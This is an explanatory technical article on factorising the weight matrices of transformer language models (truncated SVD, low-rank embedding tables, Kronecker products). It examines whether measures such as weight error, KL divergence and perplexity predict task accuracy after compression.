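# Matrix and tensor factorisation of transformer language models, and whether approximation error predicts task accuracy

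## Factorising a language model and measuring what is lost

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Almost all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in a few hundred large matrices. Factorisation shrinks the model by replacing such a matrix with a product of smaller matrices or tensors (arrays with more than two indices) that approximates it. Other ways to compress a model include quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes numbers or whole layers.

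The approximation is rarely exact, and its error can be measured in many ways. The methods that need the least compute compare the original matrix with its approximation without running the model. Those that need the most have the compressed model solve mathematics problems or write programs, and count the correct results. Developers care about task accuracy, the share of correct answers on a task, but they often measure the error in the matrices, or something in between, such as how well the compressed model predicts ordinary text. This uses a fidelity metric, meaning any measure of closeness to the original model, as a proxy for task accuracy. How well this works depends on the metric, the task and what the proxy is used for.

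### The three kinds of weight matrix

Meta's Llama 2 7B, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Llama 2*, is a convenient example. It is old by 2026 standards, but compression papers still test on it. The model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes that vector through 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

The embedding table has 32,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model first looks up the row for each input token and uses it as the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, an output head the same size as the embedding table turns the final vector into 32,000 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

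Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, called the attention projections. The query and key projections produce vectors that the model compares to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. The model uses those weights to sum the vectors produced by the value projection, and the output projection maps the sum back into the residual stream.

Feed-forward layers process every token separately. In Llama 2, a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix each expand the token's vector from 4,096 to 11,008 numbers. The model applies a non-linear function to the gate's output, multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, and uses a "down" matrix to return to 4,096. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), reports that these layers typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. It also cites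 research that treats them as a memory for facts, so damaging them could plausibly reduce the model's knowledge as well as its fluency.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) lists the shape of every matrix in Llama 2 7B. Multiplying each matrix's dimensions gives its parameter count, from which its share of the model's parameters can be calculated.

| Kind of matrix | Shape | How many | Parameters | Share of the model |
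| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding table and output head | 32,000 × 4,096 | 2 | 262 million | 4% |
| Attention projections | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 | 2,147 million | 32% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 11,008 | 96 | 4,329 million | 64% |

The total is 6.74 billion. These shares limit how many parameters any method can save. A method that compresses only the attention projections removes 16% of the model if it halves them, and would remove less than a third even if it deleted them. The shares also differ between models. Tarasov and colleagues find that the embedding table of Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, holds 525 million parameters, about 6.5% of the total. The output head is a separate matrix of the same size, so the two together hold 13%.

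### Truncated SVD and the break-even rank

Every m × n matrix W has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. The vectors u have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v. When a layer multiplies an input x by W, each term takes the amount of x that lies along its u, multiplies it by its σ, and adds that much of its v to the output. A term with a tiny σ contributes little unless the input lies mostly along that term's u.

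Truncated SVD keeps only the k largest terms, where k is the rank of the factorisation. The layer then stores an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix in place of W.

The usual measure of the loss is the weight error, which is the Frobenius norm of the difference between W and its replacement. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or lower has a smaller weight error than the SVD truncated to k terms, whose error is the square root of the sum of the squared dropped singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of √130, or about 11.4. Keeping two terms gives an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, which is about 20% of the original norm.

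Truncated SVD is also optimal in every other norm that rotations leave unchanged, as Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*. One of these is the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector and equals the matrix's largest singular value. In the example, the operator norm of the error is 2, the largest singular value dropped.

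The two factors hold k(m + n) numbers and the original holds mn, so factorisation saves parameters only when k(m + n) < mn, that is, when

k < mn / (m + n).

Factorising a matrix saves parameters only below its break-even rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 attention projection, this is 2,048, half of the full rank. For a 4,096 × 11,008 feed-forward matrix it is about 2,985, or 73% of the full rank of 4,096, and for the embedding table it is about 3,631, or 89%. The longer and thinner the matrix, the fewer singular values have to be dropped before factorising saves anything. The number of multiplications per token breaks even at the same rank.

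Below the break-even rank, the share of parameters removed is 1 − k(m + n)/mn. Papers often report a "compression ratio" instead, but its meaning varies. *Swift-SVD* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of parameters kept, so a ratio of 0.8 means 20% are removed.

To halve the parameters in one of Llama 2 7B's attention projections, truncated SVD has to drop three-quarters of the singular values and keep 1,024. To remove 20% of the whole model's parameters, it has to cut every feed-forward matrix to about rank 2,056 if it compresses only those, or every attention projection to about rank 763 if it compresses only those.

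The weight error then depends on how fast the singular values fall. In the worst case they are all equal. Cutting such a square matrix to its break-even rank, where the factors have as many parameters as the original, gives a weight error of 71% of the matrix's norm. At half the parameters the error is 87%. Factorisation can save parameters with little weight error only if a small fraction of the singular values accounts for most of the norm.

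Other factorisations use more structured products. Kronecker products tile a large matrix with scaled copies of a small one, and the Tucker and tensor-train formats first reshape the weights into a tensor. These factorisations can be much smaller than two plain factors, and the same measures of damage apply to them.

### From the weights to the answers

Seven measures are in common use. They range from measures of the weights alone to measures of finished answers, and each covers more of the model and the task than the one before.

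**Weight error** can be computed from the original matrix and its approximation alone. It counts every entry equally, so it treats every input direction as equally likely, though real inputs are far from evenly distributed across directions.

**Output error** is the difference between what the original and the approximated layer compute on real inputs. If the rows of X are the activations that reach a layer when the model processes some sample text, called calibration data, the output error is the Frobenius norm of XW − XŴ, where Ŵ is the approximation. Output error and weight error can rank two approximations in opposite orders. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and the typical input is (0.01, 10), so the correct output is (0.1, 10). Truncated SVD at rank one keeps the factor of 10, which gives a weight error of 1 but an output of (0.1, 0), losing nearly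 all of the correct output. Keeping the factor of 1 instead gives a weight error of 10 but an output of (0, 10), which is almost right. Qi and colleagues attribute the significant degradation from directly truncating weight matrices to this failure to account for inputs. A weakness of output error is that it depends on the sample text, so a layer that reproduces its outputs on encyclopaedia prose may do worse on arithmetic.

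**Residual-stream drift** measures the combined effect of compressing many layers, whereas output error measures one layer at a time. Zagitov and colleagues run the original and compressed models on the same tokens and compare the residual streams after the last compressed block. They record the average angle between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths. If the angle is zero and the ratio is one, the rest of the network receives the same input as in the original model.

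**Divergence between next-token distributions** compares the models at their final output. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original model's distribution over the next token and q the compressed model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

with the sum over all tokens y. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as the compressed model withdraws probability from tokens that the original favoured. No correct answer enters into it. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about skipping parts of the attention computation, gives a guarantee that carries over to any compressed model: if the original's favourite token leads the runner-up by a probability margin m, and the divergence is below m²/2, the favourite stays the same. For a margin of 0.2 the divergence has to stay below 0.02. For a margin of 0.02 it has to stay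 below 0.0002, so close calls have very little protection.

**Perplexity** measures how well the compressed model predicts real text, rather than how closely it matches the original model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it as the (geometric) average number of real choices the model has when it picks the next token. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary scores 32,000. Researchers usually treat an increase over the original model's perplexity as a loss of fidelity.

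That reading can mislead because gains and losses on individual tokens cancel out in perplexity. Suppose the original model gives probability 0.4 to each of two true tokens, and the compressed model gives 0.2 to one and 0.8 to the other. Both models have a perplexity of 2.5. If each true token had only one alternative, the average KL divergence between the models is 0.24, which is large. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes the same point about random noise, which should leave perplexity roughly unchanged when added to a model's log-probabilities but make the generated text worse. The paper recommends reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

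**Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks** is the first measure that uses questions with right answers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice, normally without the model writing anything. The options may be the full answer texts, scored without showing the model the alternatives, or just the letters A to D after a prompt that lists the alternatives. Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide by the length of the answer.

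Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model scores highest. Compression can make all four answers much less probable, which would raise perplexity on that text, without changing accuracy. It can also shift the probabilities slightly and swap two nearly tied options, turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Accuracy changes only through such swaps, so it moves in steps, while the probability of the correct answer changes smoothly.

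Measured accuracy also depends on the evaluation set-up. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters on the same classification tasks under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in question format, normalisation, metric and averaging method. The two rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6). These models had not been compressed, but if rankings of compressed models also change with the set-up, approximation error cannot predict accuracy well under every set-up.

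The score expected from guessing should also be subtracted before comparing accuracies. Touvron and colleagues report 45.3% for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. A compressed version scoring 35% would keep about three-quarters of the original accuracy but only about half of the original margin above chance.

The last measure is **accuracy on generated answers**. The model writes its answer token by token, as it would in use, and a program compares the final number with a reference or runs the generated code. GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks) work this way. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token early in a calculation can make the rest wrong.

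The same KL divergence per token guarantees much less about a long answer than about a short one, because the divergences of the single tokens add up. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* quotes the classical bound that the probability of any outcome, such as ending on the right number, can differ between the two models by at most the square root of half the total divergence. At a divergence of 0.001 per token, the probability of being right can change by at most about 2 percentage points for a one-letter answer and about 32 points for a 200-token calculation, though real losses may be far smaller. The bound applies only to divergence measured along text that the original model generates, which is not how most papers measure it.

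Measurements taken further from the weights require more compute. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the model over an input.

| Measure | Data | Labels | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight error | None | None | Arithmetic on each matrix, no forward pass |
| Output error | Calibration data | None | Forward passes of the original, then arithmetic for each layer |
| Residual-stream drift | Any text | None | Forward passes of both models, with their activations |
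| KL divergence | Any text | None | Forward passes of both models, with full distributions |
| Perplexity | Text held out from training | The text's own next tokens | One forward pass per passage |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Questions with options | The correct option | One forward pass per option, or one per question for single letters |
| Generated-answer accuracy | Questions or tasks | Reference answers or test programs | One forward pass per generated token |

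Single-letter answers take less compute to score because one pass already gives a probability for every possible next token (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). The gap at the bottom of the table is wide in practice. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) rewrote generation tasks as faster tasks that score given answers, and cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. This helps explain why a team that wants to try fifty compression settings would use perplexity.

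### Three claims about a proxy

The claim that approximation error predicts accuracy can mean that the error can be used to rank the settings of one method, rank different methods, or forecast a score. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that approximation error predicts accuracy is easiest to satisfy when it only means that, as the rank varies within one method, the settings with lower error have higher accuracy. Error and accuracy both tend to get worse as more parameters are removed, so the parameter count alone would usually produce much the same ranking. The test becomes informative when the share of parameters removed is fixed and the settings differ only in how they spread the cuts over layers. Qi and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, the layers that are easiest to approximate at low rank tend to matter most to the whole model, so they do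 not choose the allocation by reconstruction error alone. They build eleven candidate allocations, compress the model with each, and keep the one that performs best on a validation set.

Weight error can be a very poor guide to which of two techniques better compresses the same model by the same amount. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) compared a method that optimises weight error jointly across layers with SVD-LLM, which compresses each layer separately and takes activations into account. On the attention output projections of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the joint method had 37% lower weight error but worse perplexity (159 against 50) and lower accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense (30.3% against 43.5%). Its output error, summed over the layers, was about three times higher, so ranking the methods by output error gives the correct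 order. This is a single comparison by an independent researcher on one small model, though the gap in performance is too wide to be noise.

Perplexity can also fail to predict task accuracy. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed models on financial tasks and found that ranking them by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the correct order for classification but not for numerical question answering. Models quantised with GPTQ had better perplexity than those quantised with AWQ but consistently did worse on the numerical questions.

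The strongest claim is that a compressed model's accuracy, or the number of points it loses, can be predicted before running the task. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) attempts this from the singular values and the share of parameters kept. It tests the predictions appropriately, by fitting a formula on all configurations but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating. The best correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.89, for attention layers under one method. But a correlation does not give the size of the prediction error in points, which someone deciding whether to ship a compressed model needs.

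Hangya and colleagues test the three uses separately, on eight models at various stages of training rather than on compressed ones. They correlate a score that takes less compute with the generated-answer score within each model, compare how the two scores rank the models, and fit a regression to predict the generated-answer score from the other. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer was a good proxy for generated answers, with a correlation of 0.81 within models and 0.90 between the rankings. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations were −0.58 and −0.90, so the proxy that worked on mathematics ranked the models in almost the reverse order.

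A formula that predicts task accuracy well can still rank methods wrongly. If its predictions are typically off by two points, it can separate methods that are five points apart but is no help with methods one point apart. In *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of models trained with factorised weights from the start, perplexity predicted downstream task scores with a correlation of about 0.87 across 90 checkpoints. Yet Fira, which had the best perplexity at every model size, lost several task categories to CoLA, which was not among the top two on perplexity at those sizes. Most of the correlation probably comes from large differences between good and bad checkpoints, whereas the differences between competing methods are small.

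## Compressed word embeddings and the 2019 test of reconstruction error

The embedding table has far more rows than columns, so factorising it saves parameters at almost any rank. It was also a much larger share of a model in 2019 than it is now. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words, stored 768 numbers for each of about 30,000 tokens. That is 23 million of its 108 million parameters, or 21%. The input table of Llama 2 7B holds 2% of that model's parameters.

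Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, a smaller redesign of BERT, split this table in two. Each token gets a vector of 128 numbers, and one 128 × 768 matrix, shared by all tokens, expands it to full width:

- one table: 30,000 × 768 = 23,040,000
- two factors: 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768 = 3,938,304

This removes 83% of the table and about 18% of the model, and the saving grows with the model's width. In ALBERT's largest version, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a plain table would hold 123 million parameters, while the two factors hold 4.4 million. Lan and colleagues argue that a token's entry in the table needs fewer dimensions than the later vectors because it is the same in every context, while the later vectors also carry context.

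They trained the base model from scratch with four embedding widths and averaged its scores on five language-understanding tasks.

| Embedding width | Parameters in the model | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 87 million | 81.3 |
| 128 | 89 million | 81.7 |
| 256 | 93 million | 81.8 |
| 768 (no factorisation) | 108 million | 82.3 |

The narrowest embedding table lowers the score by one point. ALBERT involves no approximation error, because it never had a full table to approximate. The low rank was part of the design, and the rest of the model was trained with it. Factorising an existing table is harder.

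Training with a low-rank table from the start still does little harm in 2026 models, provided the rank is not too low. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains a low-rank table with one row per learned concept instead of one per token. At rank 256 the table was about 15 times smaller, and validation loss, MMLU and HellaSwag all matched the full version. The only decline was in a measure specific to that model, the share of the prediction that runs through the concepts, which fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) restricted the effective hidden dimension of language models during training. After 5 billion tokens, their average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 49.0% at dimension 2,048, 47.5% at 256 and 40.1% at 32.

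Two plain factors are the simplest option. Word2ket builds the table from Kronecker products, and TensorSLM uses tensor trains.

### Which error predicts the score?

May, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, compressed existing embedding tables and looked for the error measure that best predicts how well a model built on the compressed table performs. They used GloVe and fastText, which have 300 numbers per word, and BERT's table, which has 768 per token.

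They compressed these tables by four methods. Dimensionality reduction, the only low-rank factorisation among them, shortens the vectors. They used truncated SVD for fastText and BERT, and for GloVe they took the shorter vectors that its makers had trained separately. Uniform quantisation clips extreme entries and rounds the rest to evenly spaced values, so that a number can take as little as one bit instead of 32. K-means rounds each entry to the nearest of a few cluster centres. Deep compositional code learning builds each word's vector from a small set of learned basis vectors.

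They then froze each compressed embedding table and trained the rest of the model with five random seeds. The GloVe and fastText embeddings were inputs to a recurrent network that answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (the SQuAD dataset) and a convolutional network that classifies sentiment. For BERT, they fine-tuned all the other weights on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

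May and colleagues compared measures that use the Gram matrix XXᵀ, where X is the original embedding table, with one row per word. This matrix holds the inner product of every pair of word vectors, and its size does not depend on their width. They used it because the obvious measure, the weight error ‖X − X̃‖, is undefined when the compressed table X̃ has a different width from X.

The **pairwise inner product loss** is the Frobenius norm of XXᵀ − X̃X̃ᵀ, which is the weight error of the Gram matrix.

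The two **spectral errors** bound the worst case. Let K be XXᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and K̃ the same for X̃. Then Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the smallest numbers for which

(1 − Δ₁) aᵀKa ≤ aᵀK̃a ≤ (1 + Δ₂) aᵀKa

for every vector a. One of the spectral errors, Δ, is the larger of Δ₁ and Δ₂. The other, Δmax, is the larger of 1/(1 − Δ₁) and Δ₂, and can become very large when the compressed table loses a direction with a large singular value. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are small, a regularised linear model trained on the compressed table generalises about as well as one trained on the original, whatever the task.

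May and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and has an absolute value of 1 when they are identical or exactly reversed. With GloVe on SQuAD, the absolute correlations between error and question-answering score were 0.49 for the inner product loss, 0.46 for Δ and 0.62 for Δmax.

A compressed GloVe table can have higher inner product loss than another and still give better task accuracy. Quantising the table to one bit per number makes it 32 times smaller, while cutting the vectors from 300 numbers to 50 makes it only 6 times smaller. The one-bit table had over 1.3 times the inner product loss of the 50-number table, but the model trained on it scored more than 2.5 points higher on SQuAD and only 0.47 points lower than the model with the uncompressed table. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

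A likely reason is that rounding adds some noise to all 300 columns, which a trained model can average out, whereas the shorter table has permanently lost most of its directions. The comparison is imperfect because the 50-number vectors were trained separately, not made by approximating the 300-number ones. But a follow-up experiment gave a similar result. May and colleagues trained GloVe vectors with 25 to 400 numbers each, quantised them to between 1 and 32 bits per number, and found that long vectors at one bit usually did best for a given amount of memory.

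### The eigenspace overlap score

To replace these measures, May and colleagues proposed the eigenspace overlap score. Write the singular value decompositions of the two tables as X = USVᵀ and X̃ = ŨS̃Ṽᵀ. The columns of U and Ũ are the left singular vectors, which have one entry per word. If the original table has d columns and the compressed one k, the score is

𝓔 = ‖UᵀŨ‖² / max(d, k),

using the Frobenius norm. It is 1 when the columns of U and Ũ span the same space and 0 when the two spaces are perpendicular.

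The score ignores the singular values and the right singular vectors because a model trained on top can undo any change to them. A linear model with weights w has outputs Xw = USVᵀw. If the compressed table has the same left singular vectors, the weights w̃ = ṼS̃⁻¹SVᵀw produce the same outputs. For example, doubling every number in the table quadruples the Gram matrix, so the inner product loss is three times the norm of the original Gram matrix. But the trained model only has to halve its weights, and 𝓔 stays at 1.

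Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a prediction. Suppose that each of n words has a true label, that the labels are a random mixture of the columns of U with equal weight on each column, and that a linear regression learns them from noisy observations. Let R(X) be its expected squared error when it uses table X. Averaged over the random labels,

R(X̃) − R(X) = (d/n)(1 − 𝓔) − c²d(d − k)/n²,

where c² is the variance of the noise relative to that of the labels. The factor d/n is the average squared label, so the first term is the part of the signal that the compressed table cannot express. The second term is a small gain, because a narrower table fits less noise. With 400,000 words, d = 300 and c = 1, truncated SVD to 150 columns gives 𝓔 = 0.5. The extra error is then 50% of the signal, less 0.04% for the reduced fitting of noise.

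For truncated SVD the score is always k/d, whatever the singular values are. For low-rank approximations of the same table, it therefore gives no information beyond the rank, so it is useful only for comparing different methods.

It did well there. The table gives the absolute Spearman correlation with the task score, followed by the selection error rate, which is how often the measure ranked the worse of two compressed embedding tables higher. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. SST-1 is a sentiment task, MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP is a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

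| Task and table | Inner product loss | Δ | Δmax | Eigenspace overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, GloVe | 0.49 / 32% | 0.46 / 34% | 0.62 / 28% | 0.81 / 17% |
| SQuAD, fastText | 0.34 / 37% | 0.31 / 58% | 0.72 / 22% | 0.91 / 11% |
| SST-1, GloVe | 0.46 / 32% | 0.33 / 39% | 0.51 / 30% | 0.75 / 19% |
| SST-1, fastText | 0.25 / 40% | 0.29 / 57% | 0.60 / 27% | 0.73 / 20% |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.45 / 31% | 0.44 / 32% | 0.86 / 15% | 0.92 / 10% |
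| QQP, BERT | 0.45 / 32% | 0.36 / 33% | 0.86 / 16% | 0.93 / 10% |

Choosing by eigenspace overlap also lost less accuracy when the choice was wrong. In the worst case on SST-1 with GloVe, it lost 4 percentage points, against 11 for each of the other measures. These results are for the larger datasets, however. On the seven sentiment datasets, the score's correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.83, and on two of them, with GloVe, Δmax did better.

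Theorem 1 assumes that every singular direction is equally likely to matter for the task. If directions instead matter in proportion to their squared singular values, the right measure is the weight error that remains after the best linear map from the compressed table back to the original, which is the minimum of ‖X̃P − X‖² over all matrices P. May and colleagues tested this measure. On SQuAD, its correlations with the task score were 0.82 with GloVe and 0.86 with fastText, against 0.81 and 0.91 for eigenspace overlap. On SST-1 they were 0.75 and 0.64, against 0.75 and 0.73. Weight error therefore predicts the score nearly as well as eigenspace overlap, provided that it ignores distortions that a trained model can undo.

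The paper also has a theorem meant to explain why quantisation does so well. It bounds the expected loss of overlap at b bits by 20/((2ᵇ − 1)²a⁴), where a is at most 1 and shrinks with the table's smallest singular value. The loss of overlap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires at least three bits. The 32-fold compression in the experiments uses one bit, where the bound is at least 20 and so gives no guarantee.

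### When the rest of the model stays frozen

In all of these experiments, the model above the embedding table, including BERT's own layers, was trained after the compression. Someone who compresses a finished language model and uses it without further training skips that step. Suppose that a compression method applied the same rotation to every token vector. The eigenspace overlap would be 1 and the inner product loss 0, and a newly trained model would do as well as before. But a frozen language model would receive vectors unlike those its first layer was trained on. Plain weight error would detect the change. May and colleagues had to allow for this problem when they shortened BERT's vectors, so they multiplied them back to the original 768 coordinates for the pre-trained layers to use.

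Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2021), in *Direction is what you need*, tested BERT frozen and then fine-tuned. They replaced its token table with two factors, as truncated SVD does, but found the factors by gradient descent on a different objective. This objective is the usual distance between the original and approximated vectors plus a penalty on their cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If the original vector is (1, 0), the approximation (0.6, 0) is 0.4 away but points in the same direction, while (0.95, 0.3) is only 0.3 away but has turned by about 18 degrees. The new objective can be lower for (0.6, 0), even though it is farther from the original.

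The table lists the root-mean-square error per weight entry and the frozen model's perplexity on masked words. The last column gives accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning, which is 84.0% for the uncompressed BERT.

| Share of table removed | Method | Root-mean-square error | Cosine distance | Perplexity | MNLI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | SVD | 0.0223 | 0.1030 | 1,130 | 82.8% |
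| 60% | With direction | 0.0243 | 0.1024 | 670 | 83.1% |
| 80% | SVD | 0.0285 | 0.1749 | 5,035 | 81.4% |
| 80% | With direction | 0.0310 | 0.1739 | 1,776 | 81.1% |
| 90% | SVD | 0.0322 | 0.2305 | 13,501 | 76.6% |
| 90% | With direction | 0.0368 | 0.2290 | 4,478 | 79.3% |

SVD has lower weight error in every comparison, as the Eckart–Young theorem requires, but much worse perplexity. Cosine distance ranks the two methods in the same order as perplexity, but the gap is under 1%, which seems too small to explain a threefold difference in perplexity. Bałazy and colleagues also chose the best of many settings by perplexity, which favours their method on that measure.

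Fine-tuning removes most of the difference. The model with a perplexity of 13,501 is not far from guessing randomly among 30,000 tokens, yet after fine-tuning it scores 76.6% on MNLI, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Across eight tasks and three compression levels, the method with the better perplexity scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions were all at the two milder levels.

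*Revisiting Offline Compression* (Banaei, Bałazy and colleagues, 2023) tried the direction penalty on BERT's other matrices, where it helped much less. For the key projections, with 90% of the parameters removed, a light penalty cut perplexity from 45.8 to 32.5 but did not improve accuracy after fine-tuning. For the output matrices of the feed-forward layers, it raised perplexity at every strength and compression level tested. The paper suggests that direction matters in the token table because each row there, unlike the rows of the other matrices, represents a word or part of one, and much of its meaning lies in the vector's direction.

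They also recommend using perplexity before fine-tuning to predict accuracy afterwards, which takes little compute, and report that the model with the lowest perplexity usually did best. Their results for the token table contain a clear exception. One of their methods weights the SVD by Fisher information, which uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss depends on each row. The "autoencoder" is the method with the direction penalty. SST-2 is a sentiment task, and MRPC involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

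| Share of table removed | Method | Perplexity | SST-2 accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | SVD | 13,196 | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 90% | Fisher-weighted SVD | 65 | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| 90% | Autoencoder | 713 | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| 96% | SVD | 20,179 | 77.6% | 71.8% |
| 96% | Fisher-weighted SVD | 913 | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| 96% | Autoencoder | 4,926 | 82.8% | 77.5% |

Fisher-weighted SVD has by far the lowest perplexity but performs worse than the autoencoder on both tasks. At 96% compression, it also performs worse than plain SVD on SST-2, although its perplexity is 22 times lower. The Fisher weights came from Wikipedia text, so they may protect tokens common there at the expense of those used in film reviews, but Banaei and colleagues did not test this.

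Perplexity is no better for comparing different kinds of matrix. Removing 67% of the key projections with SVD left perplexity at 22 and MRPC accuracy at 77.5%. Doing the same to the feed-forward output matrices gave a perplexity of 100 and an accuracy of 84.1%, the same as the uncompressed model.

The output head is at the other end of the network, so no later layer can compensate for a change to it. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested the output heads of ten frozen models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which truncated SVD would drop first, and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average over other documents. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but it affected the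 loss and the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence, several times more.

The reason is that distance counts all tokens equally, while the prediction depends on the few that are plausible. After "She poured the milk into the", raising the scores of "cup" and "glass" together hardly changes the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it. Xu found that the smallest singular directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss, but the effect still carried over to actual compression. Truncating the output head by singular value changed the scores less than dropping random directions did, yet raised the loss more.

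## Kronecker products followed by retraining

Truncated SVD saves parameters by lowering a matrix's rank. A Kronecker factorisation can save far more and still keep the full rank, but every block of the resulting matrix must be a multiple of the same smaller matrix. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with B multiplied by that entry. If A is m₁ × n₁ and B is m₂ × n₂, the product is m₁m₂ × n₁n₂, but the factors hold only m₁n₁ + m₂n₂ numbers.

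The rank of a Kronecker product A ⊗ B is the rank of A times the rank of B. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a feed-forward matrix has 3,072 × 768 entries, or 2.36 million. *Krony-PT* (Ben Ayad, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2024) lists a Kronecker product with the same shape and the same maximum rank that stores only 3,200 numbers. A full-rank product can still be a poor approximation, because every block has to be a multiple of the same small matrix. A sum of products, A₁ ⊗ B₁ + A₂ ⊗ B₂ + …, loosens this constraint but adds parameters.

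A layer can use the factors without building the full matrix. It reshapes the input x into an n₂ × n₁ matrix X, computes BXAᵀ, and flattens the result into a vector.

### Finding the factors with the smallest weight error

Van Loan and Pitsianis published the standard algorithm in 1993. It turns the problem into an ordinary truncated SVD:

1. Choose a block shape m₂ × n₂ and cut the matrix W into blocks of that shape. There are m₁n₁ of them.
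2. Write out the entries of each block as one row of a new matrix, R(W).
3. Take the truncated SVD of R(W) and keep k terms.
4. Fold each left singular vector back into an m₁ × n₁ matrix Aᵢ and each right singular vector into an m₂ × n₂ matrix Bᵢ, and multiply both by the square root of the singular value.

This works because every block of A ⊗ B is a multiple of B, so the rows of R(A ⊗ B) are all multiples of one vector and R(A ⊗ B) has rank one. Rearranging only moves entries, so it doesn't change the Frobenius norm. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the smallest possible weight error is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared singular values dropped from R(W).

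Take this matrix, cut into 2 × 2 blocks:

```
 4   2  |  1   0
 2   4  |  0  -1
--------+--------
 1   0  |  4   2
 0  -1  |  2   4
```

Writing each block as a row gives R(W):

```
 4   2   2   4
 1   0   0  -1
 1   0   0  -1
 4   2   2   4
```

Its singular values are √80 (about 8.94), 2, 0 and 0. Keeping the largest gives a multiple of the identity matrix for A and a multiple of the top-left block for B. Their product reproduces the two diagonal blocks exactly and puts zeros everywhere else. It misses four entries of size 1, so the weight error is √4 = 2, the singular value that was dropped. That is 22% of the norm of W, which is √84. (The match holds only for the Frobenius norm. The operator norm of this error is 1.)

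The result depends on the block shape. With 1 × 4 blocks, A is a column of four numbers and B is a row of four, so the factors still hold eight numbers. But R(W) is W, and the algorithm reduces to truncated SVD at rank one. The singular values of W are 6.24, 6.24, 1.76 and 1.76, so the error is 6.72, or 73% of the norm of W.

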